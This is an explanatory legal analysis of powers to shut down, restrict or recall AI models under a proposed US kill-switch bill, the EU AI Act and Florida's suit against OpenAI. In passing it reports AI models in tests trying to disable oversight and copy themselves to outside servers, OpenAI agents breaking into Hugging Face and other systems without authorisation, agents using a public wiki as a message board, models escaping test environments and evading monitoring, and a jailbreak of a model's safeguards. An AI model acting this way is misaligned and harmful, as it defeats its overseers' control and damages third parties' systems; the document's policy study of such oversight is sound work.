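Wilfully violating an export-control order can lead to prison, but the bill creates no crimes. The power that Commerce improvised in June is therefore harsher than the one the sponsors wrote for the purpose. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still send another "is informed" letter.

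### A model that has not yet done harm

Commerce restricted Fable 5 because of what attackers might do with it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not act on that basis, because the emergency power requires a determination that a covered incident "has occurred".

One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds do not require any harm. They include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding a capability or action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario"). The Secretary could therefore act on early misbehaviour by a deployed model, but not on a prediction, even if laboratory tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

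A jailbreak is harder to classify. The bill's examples of lost control include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes context. When a user tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack, the model does what its developer told it not to do, and an official who wanted to act could call that a loss of control. But on this reading, many jailbreaks would justify an emergency order. It seems more natural to say that a jailbroken model is under the control of the wrong person. The definition also excludes testing, and Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 by probing the model's safeguards, which probably counts as testing.

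The sponsors describe their bill more broadly. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as a response to both the Fable 5 and OpenAI incidents. In the release, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill itself, the words "credible risk" appear in the clause on the controls that companies must maintain, not in the clause on emergency orders. A company might therefore have to be able to suspend a risky model before any incident, although the Secretary could not yet order it to do so.

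### An incident during a test

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is reasonable because developers find out whether a model will resist shutdown by giving it the chance, and they would do this less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown order. But it also rules out some of the test results used to argue for the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supports the bill partly because models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers.

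OpenAI's agent also started out in a test, which the company described as "an internal evaluation" that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call. CyberScoop's article concludes that the exclusion covers the scenarios that led to the bill. However, it may not cover this incident, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the agent had reached another company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. The narrower reading of the exclusion fits its purpose better, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test.

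Even on that reading, the bill would not cover one of the two models involved. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI was not yet offering this model to customers or earning money from it. CISA could try to cover unreleased models by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, but it could not remove the testing exclusion, because the bill gives it no power to redefine a covered incident. Congress could solve most of the problem by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

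### A model that people have already downloaded

Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can no longer stop a copy that causes a covered incident.

The bill may not apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. To be covered, the developer would have to provide the model through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which does not seem to describe a download, and earn $500 million from the model, which it may be giving away. A company that runs copies for paying customers could be covered separately, but only if it also earned that much from the model. If the Secretary ordered a large host to stop, its customers could move to a smaller one that the bill does not cover.

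The rules would require a developer that both sells hosted access and publishes the weights to be able to "stop inference" of its model. Read literally, this is impossible once other people have the weights, so the bill would in effect prohibit large companies from publishing the weights of their most expensive models. On a milder reading, the duty covers only the servers that the company controls, and an order would leave other people's copies running. The text is ambiguous, although CISA must consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions. The literal reading would prevent the spread of future models that their developers cannot stop, but it would seriously hamper researchers who rely on open weights. Under either reading, copies that people already have could keep running.

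### Whether a required off switch makes systems safer

The sponsors mainly argue that nothing currently requires developers to be able to stop their own models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that leading companies have agreed to show new AI tools to the US authorities before release, but this voluntary arrangement does not require a shutdown mechanism. Lieu argues that the need is growing as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the controls to a car's brakes, which make it possible to drive fast. He expects developers that can reliably stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

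Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters could support requiring companies to have an off switch without wanting an official to decide when to use it.

CyberScoop's article calls the switch a backdoor that attackers will try to use. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw that let other people exploit that access. The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because the chip put secrets at risk, whereas a shutdown mechanism puts a service's availability at risk.

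The objection is weak for hosted models. Anthropic needed no new mechanism to take Fable 5 offline in an evening. Under the bill, an official would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the government would not have direct access to the shutdown controls. The objection is more persuasive for agents that run inside customers' systems. If the rules led developers to build remote shutdown into software at a bank or a power company, a criminal who stole access to that mechanism could switch off many customers' agents at once. CISA could require strong protection for shutdown controls, but the bill does not tell it to.

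The other serious worry is that a shutdown could harm those who depend on the model. CyberScoop's article mentions banking, power grids and water systems, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses generally. The bill partly addresses this by requiring CISA, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving operations to a backup. However, the clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the *incident*, and does not mention the harm that the shutdown itself would cause. An arbitral tribunal applying the Model Law has to weigh the harm on both sides before it orders an interim measure, and adding that requirement to the bill would answer much of the objection.

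The article also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if Washington can have them switched off. They have had reason to do so since June, when the export controls cut off every foreign customer of two models. A shutdown power limited to defined incidents might reassure them a little if it replaced the export power instead of adding to it.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the discussion is premature. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. But monitoring is useful only if someone can act on what it finds, and the bill also deals with companies that can stop their models but do not want to. DW mentions a concern that later models may become able to bypass a kill switch,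 in which case an order would come too late however quickly the company obeyed.

### Blocking a model before it is trained

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to act much earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block, or at least discourage, the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe, but warned against overly broad regulatory power. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and proposed letting the government block risky training. He would combine this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

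A power over training would avoid several of the House bill's difficulties. Officials could act on a risk without waiting for an incident, they could reach a model that a company had never released, and they would not have to track down downloaded copies. A mistaken order would also do less damage, because it would delay the developer without cutting off a hospital or a bank that relied on the model.

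An official deciding whether to block training would have weaker evidence than the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have an actual incident to investigate. The official would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. Evaluators inside the company could help with that, which is a good reason to create their role and the power over training at the same time. But a power over training could not replace a shutdown power, because it would not stop a dangerous model already in use.

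Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules, since a large developer can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But the rules would bind Anthropic too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a delay to the company's own training at the same time. That delay is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

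Some senators have been working on a similar idea. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The bill would also override state AI laws.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither chamber has passed a shutdown bill. H.R. 9917 was introduced in the House on 23 July, according to the official record, and Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House, on 18 November, so his influence is growing.

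Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the Senate's version, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it on 16 September. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Paul as saying that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry on the floor in one day without hearing from the people involved. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything.

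Paul objected to the procedure as much as to the bill, and committee hearings could address his objection. There is little time for them, because bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Lieu. But Giella recalls that before the midterm elections President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

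## The European Commission's power to restrict or recall an AI model

The European Union already has a law of the kind Congress is debating. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses, but it needs national authorities to collect the fine, and it cannot take the model offline itself.

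### Who supervises what

The EU AI Act distinguishes a *general-purpose model*, which can do many different tasks, from an *AI system*, the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model but cannot do so themselves.

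The Act originally made national *market surveillance authorities*, which also check the safety of ordinary products, responsible for most AI systems. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) moved many of the most widely used systems to the AI Office. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and for systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would normally deal with a breach involving Anthropic's own Claude app, while the German authority would deal with one involving a recruitment tool that a German software company had built on Claude.

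### From an evaluation to a request for recall

The European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It can begin by requesting documents under Article 91. If the documents do not show whether a developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert.

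*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July 2026, sets procedural rules that let it request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure to evaluate the model. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the rules do not limit it to those levels. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers try. A recall that followed such an evaluation would rest on better evidence than Anthropic says it received in June, when officials gave it only a verbal account of the jailbreak.

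Under Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request action on a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to a recall, although a recall is the harshest measure. Read literally, the article allows the Commission to request a recall without evaluating anything. EU judges would probably demand at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

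The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Anthropic also got its models back from the Commerce Department after making promises, but no statute set out how that bargain should work.

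The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, not for models; the definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off new and existing customers together. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking down the download page, but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

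These powers cover only the EU market, so a developer could comply by cutting off customers in the EU and continuing to serve everyone else. Anthropic did not have that option in June, because the US order depended on each user's nationality as well as their location.

### Whether a request binds the developer

A company can be fined for refusing a request under Article 93, but the article's wording gives a developer some grounds for treating the request as optional. Articles 91 and 92 also speak of requests, but both add that the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Article 93 has no equivalent sentence. The July amendments are firmer about AI systems, where the AI Office can "order" a company to comply. They also distinguish between a simple request for information, which a company need not answer, and a formal decision, which it must.

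However, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". The Act lists this failure separately from breaches of its other rules, so the Commission can fine the developer for it without proving that the model was unlawful. Recital 169, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also treats these fines as a way of enforcing developers' obligations. Recitals are not binding, but EU judges use them to interpret a law.

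The second reading is more convincing, because fining a company for refusing a request it was free to refuse would make little sense. A developer that receives an Article 93 request therefore has a legal duty to comply, although the Commission can only respond to a refusal with a fine.

Whether a recall request is binding also affects when a developer can go to court. EU judges review only acts with binding legal effects, so a developer that wanted immediate review of a request would have to argue that it was binding. Recital 169 provides for judicial review of all the Commission's "decisions" under the Act, but the Commission could reply that a request is not a decision. If judges accepted that, the developer would have to refuse the request, wait for a fine and challenge the fine. Anthropic faced a similar choice in June, when disobeying was the surest way to get a hearing.

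The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent, could owe more than €9 billion. But 3% of annual turnover is only about eleven days' worth. If a developer earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about six weeks of its EU turnover. A developer that expected a dispute to last longer than that might prefer to pay the fine rather than comply.

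The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. It could presumably fine a developer again for continuing to refuse, but Article 101 gives it no power to impose a daily penalty on the developer of a model. The term "periodic penalty payment" does appear in the article's rules for setting the amount, but this looks like a drafting slip.

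### Interim measures against a model

The procedural rules contain a faster option that resembles an arbitrator's interim measure. They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 5(3) lets the Commission "order interim measures" before it opens proceedings for a fine, and these can include keeping a model off the EU market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears, on the evidence so far, to have broken the AI Act.

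This wording is stronger than Article 93's, but the sanctions are less clear. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to prove the underlying infringement or persuade a court that the order counted as an Article 93 request.

A developer could also question whether the Commission had the power to adopt Article 5(3). The Commission adopted the rules under two provisions of the AI Act that let it make arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. An order to take a model off the market is arguably neither, and the Commission cannot give itself a power that the EU's legislators did not grant. Its best answer is that Article 93 already lets it request the same result, so the new rules only set the procedure. But Article 5(3) would then let the Commission only request that a developer withdraw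 a model, not order it.

A developer would at least have a right to be heard. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Officials must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before acting against it. In urgent cases they may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The hearing is before the same officials who made the order, as it would be under the AI Kill Switch Act. Still, Anthropic had no comparable right when it received the Commerce Department's letter. Article 5(3) sets no expiry date for an interim order and no deadline for opening the proceedings that are supposed to follow it.

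This power requires an apparent infringement, so the Commission would have found it hard to use against Fable 5. A jailbreak does not in itself break the AI Act. The Commission would have had to show that Anthropic had neglected a duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, but Anthropic had put classifiers on the model for that purpose. The power is even harder to use against older models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so until then the Commission can hardly accuse them of an infringement.

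### Taking a system off the market

National authorities have firmer powers over AI systems. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the law for a particular product requires it.

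If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must take "all appropriate provisional measures" to restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, or to withdraw or recall it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries' authorities must ensure that suitable restrictions apply in their markets.

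These measures are provisional only because other countries may still disagree. Unlike an arbitrator granting an interim measure, the national authority has already found that the system breaks the law. The slowest stage may therefore be the initial evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline.

The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises, along with several others. It can fine a company for each day it delays a corrective measure, by up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. At the maximum rate, the total would take 219 days to reach 3% of annual turnover, so a rich company could hold out for some time. But because the total keeps growing, the AI Office can apply more pressure than the Commission can when a developer ignores a request about a model.

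The Commission can also enter and seal a company's premises in the EU during an inspection. If the company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help and can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge may check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

The AI Office can bypass a company that refuses to cooperate. The 2019 regulation allows authorities to require internet companies to restrict access to a website when nothing else would remove a serious risk. For a hosted chatbot, this would cut off most European users, though the servers would keep running elsewhere. The July amendments give the AI Office this power over AI systems, but Article 93 contains nothing similar for models.

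### What officials have to wait for

For now, there are few rules to enforce with the stronger powers over systems. According to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024), the Article 79 procedure should cover banned systems, *high-risk* systems, and systems that present a risk and break the Act's transparency rules. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products such as lifts. The July amendments postponed the main duties of high-risk systems' developers from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

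Until then, an authority relying on the AI Act will mostly have to show that a system is banned or fails to disclose that it is AI. The bans include harmful manipulation and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Officials can sometimes use another law, such as data protection law in the case of the chatbot Grok. But if the concern is that the Claude app helps people hack into computers, the bans and transparency rules are little help. The AI Office would have to rely on the rules for the underlying model, and therefore on Article 93 or the new interim measures.

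The same postponement affects *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work. Article 26 requires a deployer, without waiting for an official's order, to stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the system's developer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. An employer that found its recruitment software rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity would have to use another method while the problem was investigated.

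This is the one suspension duty in the Act that works well for open-weight models. A company that has built a high-risk system on a downloaded model and runs it on its own servers has the duty to suspend the system and is able to do so. But the duty depends on the company noticing the danger and admitting to it, which may lose the company money.

Deployers will have this duty only from the new dates in 2027 and 2028. Even then, it will generally not cover a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that bought recruitment software in November 2027 could keep using it without any duty under Article 26 if the software's design never changed significantly. Developers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

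### Challenging a decision and collecting a fine

A developer that challenges a binding Commission decision must normally obey it while the case is pending. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bringing a case before the EU's Court of Justice does not suspend the decision, but the Court can grant a stay if it considers that the circumstances require one. To obtain a stay, the developer would have to show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and the judges would weigh its interests against the public's.

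A developer would find that test hard to meet. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable harm unless the loss threatens a company's survival, and few of the largest AI developers would go out of business if they lost their European customers for a year. A small European developer with one product might have a better chance. The Commission therefore has the advantage while the case continues, as the US government does during an appeal against an export-control order.

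The Commission has no bailiffs, so it relies on member states to enforce its fines. Article 299 of the same treaty makes its decisions enforceable when they require a company to pay money. Once a national authority has checked only that the decision is authentic, the Commission can have the company's assets seized under that country's rules of civil procedure. Only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend enforcement, although national courts can hear complaints that officials are carrying it out improperly.

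The Commission thus depends on national authorities to enforce its fines, much as arbitrators depend on courts. Its position is much better than Amazon's in India, because the treaty obliges all 27 member states to help and leaves national judges almost no grounds for refusing. Article 299 has no effect outside the EU, however. A developer with no assets in Europe could ignore a fine much as EuroChem ignored the English courts, although national authorities might still be able to seize payments from its European customers.

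Article 299 also applies only to orders to pay money. If the Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model and the developer refuses, a national court can enforce the resulting fine, but the treaty doesn't let the Commission have national officers enforce the withdrawal. The construction company in the ICC case had the same problem when it won a penalty but never got the escrow deposit.

### The recall warning of September 2026

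The Commission first spoke publicly about recalling models in connection with specific incidents on 11 September 2026, less than six weeks after its enforcement powers began. A journalist had asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

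Regnier made the power sound more direct than it is. Under Article 93, the Commission asks the developer to recall a model, and the developer either does so or risks a fine. The warning may still have had some effect without any formal step, because a developer that sells to European businesses has reason to worry if its customers prepare to switch to another model in case theirs becomes unavailable, as Cornelißen advises them to do.

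The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model under Article 93 by early December. Its known actions have been much milder. In late August the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, most of which it was not already in informal contact with. OpenAI filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

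Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to use its strongest power, and the Commission has said it prefers dialogue. It may also lack the staff for a serious confrontation. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

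### The WhatsApp order: interim measures in practice

A competition case is the best recent evidence of how quickly the Commission can impose an interim measure. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. The order restored access to AI services rather than suspending one, and it did not concern safety. But the legal test was similar to the one in the new AI rules, and the order applied to a large American technology company that disagreed with the Commission.

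In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms so that its own assistant, Meta AI, would be the only general-purpose assistant on the app. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December. In March 2026 Meta agreed to readmit its rivals, but only for a fee. According to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), the Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban.

To act before finishing its investigation, the Commission had to show a prima facie infringement, in this case an apparent abuse of Meta's dominant position, and a risk of "serious and irreparable" harm to competition. The AI rules require only a risk of serious damage, so in that respect an order against a model should be easier to justify.

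In the full decision it published on 20 October, the Commission rejected three arguments from Meta. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta denied that rivals needed WhatsApp, blamed technical pressures for their exclusion, and argued that the fees had restored meaningful access. The Commission ordered Meta to bring back the earlier conditions, including free service messages, for up to three years while the investigation continues. Three years is a long time for a temporary order, but Article 5(3) of the AI rules does not require any time limit.

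Competition law also gives the Commission clearer means of enforcement. Under the EU's 2003 competition regulation, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying an interim order, and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The AI rules repeat much of that regulation's wording on interim measures but omit its penalties for disobeying them.

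Even with those penalties available, the Commission has rarely used interim measures in competition cases. According to Houthoff, the two previous orders were against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and the data company IMS Health in 2001. The EU's General Court suspended the 2001 order, and Houthoff thinks this probably discouraged the Commission from issuing another for nearly two decades. A single stay may therefore influence officials for years, even though Article 278 makes stays the exception.

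The Meta order took 187 days from the opening of the investigation, and about eight months from the change of policy. The emergency arbitrators in the Amazon and Yahoo cases each needed less than three weeks. Some of the difference arises because competition law requires officials to define a market and show that a company dominates it. Meta also changed its policy again halfway through, and the Commission had to assess the new one.

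An AI case could move faster, because the Commission would not need to prove dominance and, if the case were urgent, could act first and hear it afterwards. But officials would be using an untested power, and the developer could dispute both the danger and the rules themselves. At the speed of the WhatsApp case, an investigation opened on the day of Fable 5's release would have produced an order in mid-December 2026, more than five months after Anthropic had fixed the reported jailbreak and put the model back online.

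## Florida v OpenAI and the Grok cases: officials who must ask a judge

The European Commission can at least fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a model. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, cannot suspend an AI system himself, so on 28 September 2026 he asked a state judge to restrict OpenAI. He does not appear to have received a ruling by early December. Ireland's data protection regulator also had to go to court, in August 2024, to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts. X agreed to most of what the regulator wanted within two days.

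### What a US judge has to be persuaded of

In the United States, a party that wants a preliminary injunction must normally meet the test the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). It must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. A court will normally refuse the injunction if any one of these is missing.

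This is stricter than the Model Law's test for an interim measure, which requires only a reasonable possibility that the requesting party will win and does not require the tribunal to consider the public interest. Considering the public interest makes sense for a court whose order may affect people outside the case, such as the millions who use a chatbot.

*Winter* also shows how the test works when the science is disputed. Environmental groups wanted the US Navy to limit its use of sonar in training off southern California because they believed sonar injured whales and dolphins. The Navy disputed how much harm it did. The lower courts had imposed limits partly because serious harm was possible. The Supreme Court held that harm had to be likely, and lifted the two limits the Navy contested. The Court never settled how dangerous sonar was, because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training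 outweighed even likely injury to the animals.

Florida's courts apply a similar test and require a substantial likelihood of success, but two rules help Uthmeier. Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to protect public health, safety or welfare, although OpenAI could dispute whether that presumption extends to an order this broad. A judge may also excuse the state from posting a bond, which would cover the other side's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. In Singapore, by contrast, Amazon had to promise to pay damages.

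### What Florida asked for

Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over its alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. On 1 June he also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County. When he announced the suit, he talked about making them pay and getting parental controls added to ChatGPT.

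By September, Uthmeier was asking for much more, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. He also wanted OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. Two further requests sought to curb the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and its prolonging of conversations to keep people engaged.

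Much of his evidence concerns OpenAI's agents, not its chatbot. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the code-sharing service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health site. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, add that he relied on an Axios report published two days before he filed. According to that report, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved badly, for example by escaping from test environments or trying to evade monitoring.

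Uthmeier's most unusual argument is that OpenAI has already agreed with him. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. Altman had spoken publicly in favour of slowing down, and the company had just paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

In a brief public reply, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair answer to the argument about the mast, because a developer can want a rule that slows everyone down and still oppose an injunction that slows only itself.

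The pause is harder to assess. OpenAI can argue that because it has already stopped, there is no urgent harm to prevent. US courts are wary of that argument because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case ends. The voluntary pause also makes an injunction less burdensome for OpenAI, at least until it wants to resume.

### How well the law fits each request

Most of the case rests on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. Under the Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A judge who found that OpenAI's assurances met this test could order the company to change its advertising, which would cost it little and is a routine use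 of the law.

The children's data claim depends on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The act applies only to online services that are directed to children or have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information. It requires them to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida says that OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as anyone types a message, even without an account, and that a child can open an account by entering a false date of birth.

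It is doubtful that this amounts to actual knowledge, because a company can be certain that some of its users are lying about their age without knowing which ones. The complaint makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find proof later. That is normal at the start of a lawsuit, but an injunction requires evidence.

The request to halt development has the weakest basis. The Florida law applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. An unreleased model in a San Francisco data centre has not been advertised or provided to anyone in Florida. Uthmeier could rely instead on his other claims, which include negligence and public nuisance, but he filed the complaint in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it focuses on harm to ChatGPT's users. He can use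 the later incidents to show that OpenAI's assurances about safety were false, but he would need much more to justify an order about how OpenAI trains its next model.

The Act's penalties would not solve the problem of delay, because OpenAI would owe them only at the end of the case and could carry on as before until then. Florida can claim up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair. If a court counted each of 100,000 underage users as one violation, OpenAI could owe up to $1 billion. Only an injunction would restrain OpenAI during the case, since disobeying one is contempt of court. OpenAI does business in Florida, so it could not ignore a fine there as EuroChem did in England.

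### Three months in the wrong court

A dispute over which court should hear the case delayed Florida for most of the summer. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to COPPA, a federal law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida asked on 10 July for the case to be sent back to state court, arguing that it had sued only under state law. Florida had drafted the complaint with this dispute in mind, treating a breach of COPPA as an unfair practice under Florida law and expressly disclaiming any attempt to enforce the federal statute.

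Florida's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). The federal judge agreed with them about jurisdiction and sent the suit back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported the decision on 10 September, 101 days after Uthmeier sued.

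A defendant can move a case from state to federal court by filing a notice, without a judge's permission, and the state court has to stop work until a federal judge sends the case back. Uthmeier could have asked the federal judge for an injunction in the meantime, but he would have been asking a court that he said had no power over the case. The move certainly caused delay, but it is hard to say whether that was its purpose, because OpenAI's legal argument was respectable enough to need an answer.

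Uthmeier filed his motion 18 days after the report of the ruling. By 5 December, 187 days after Florida sued, no injunction had been reported. The European Commission spent the same number of days on its WhatsApp order.

### Why a judge may hesitate

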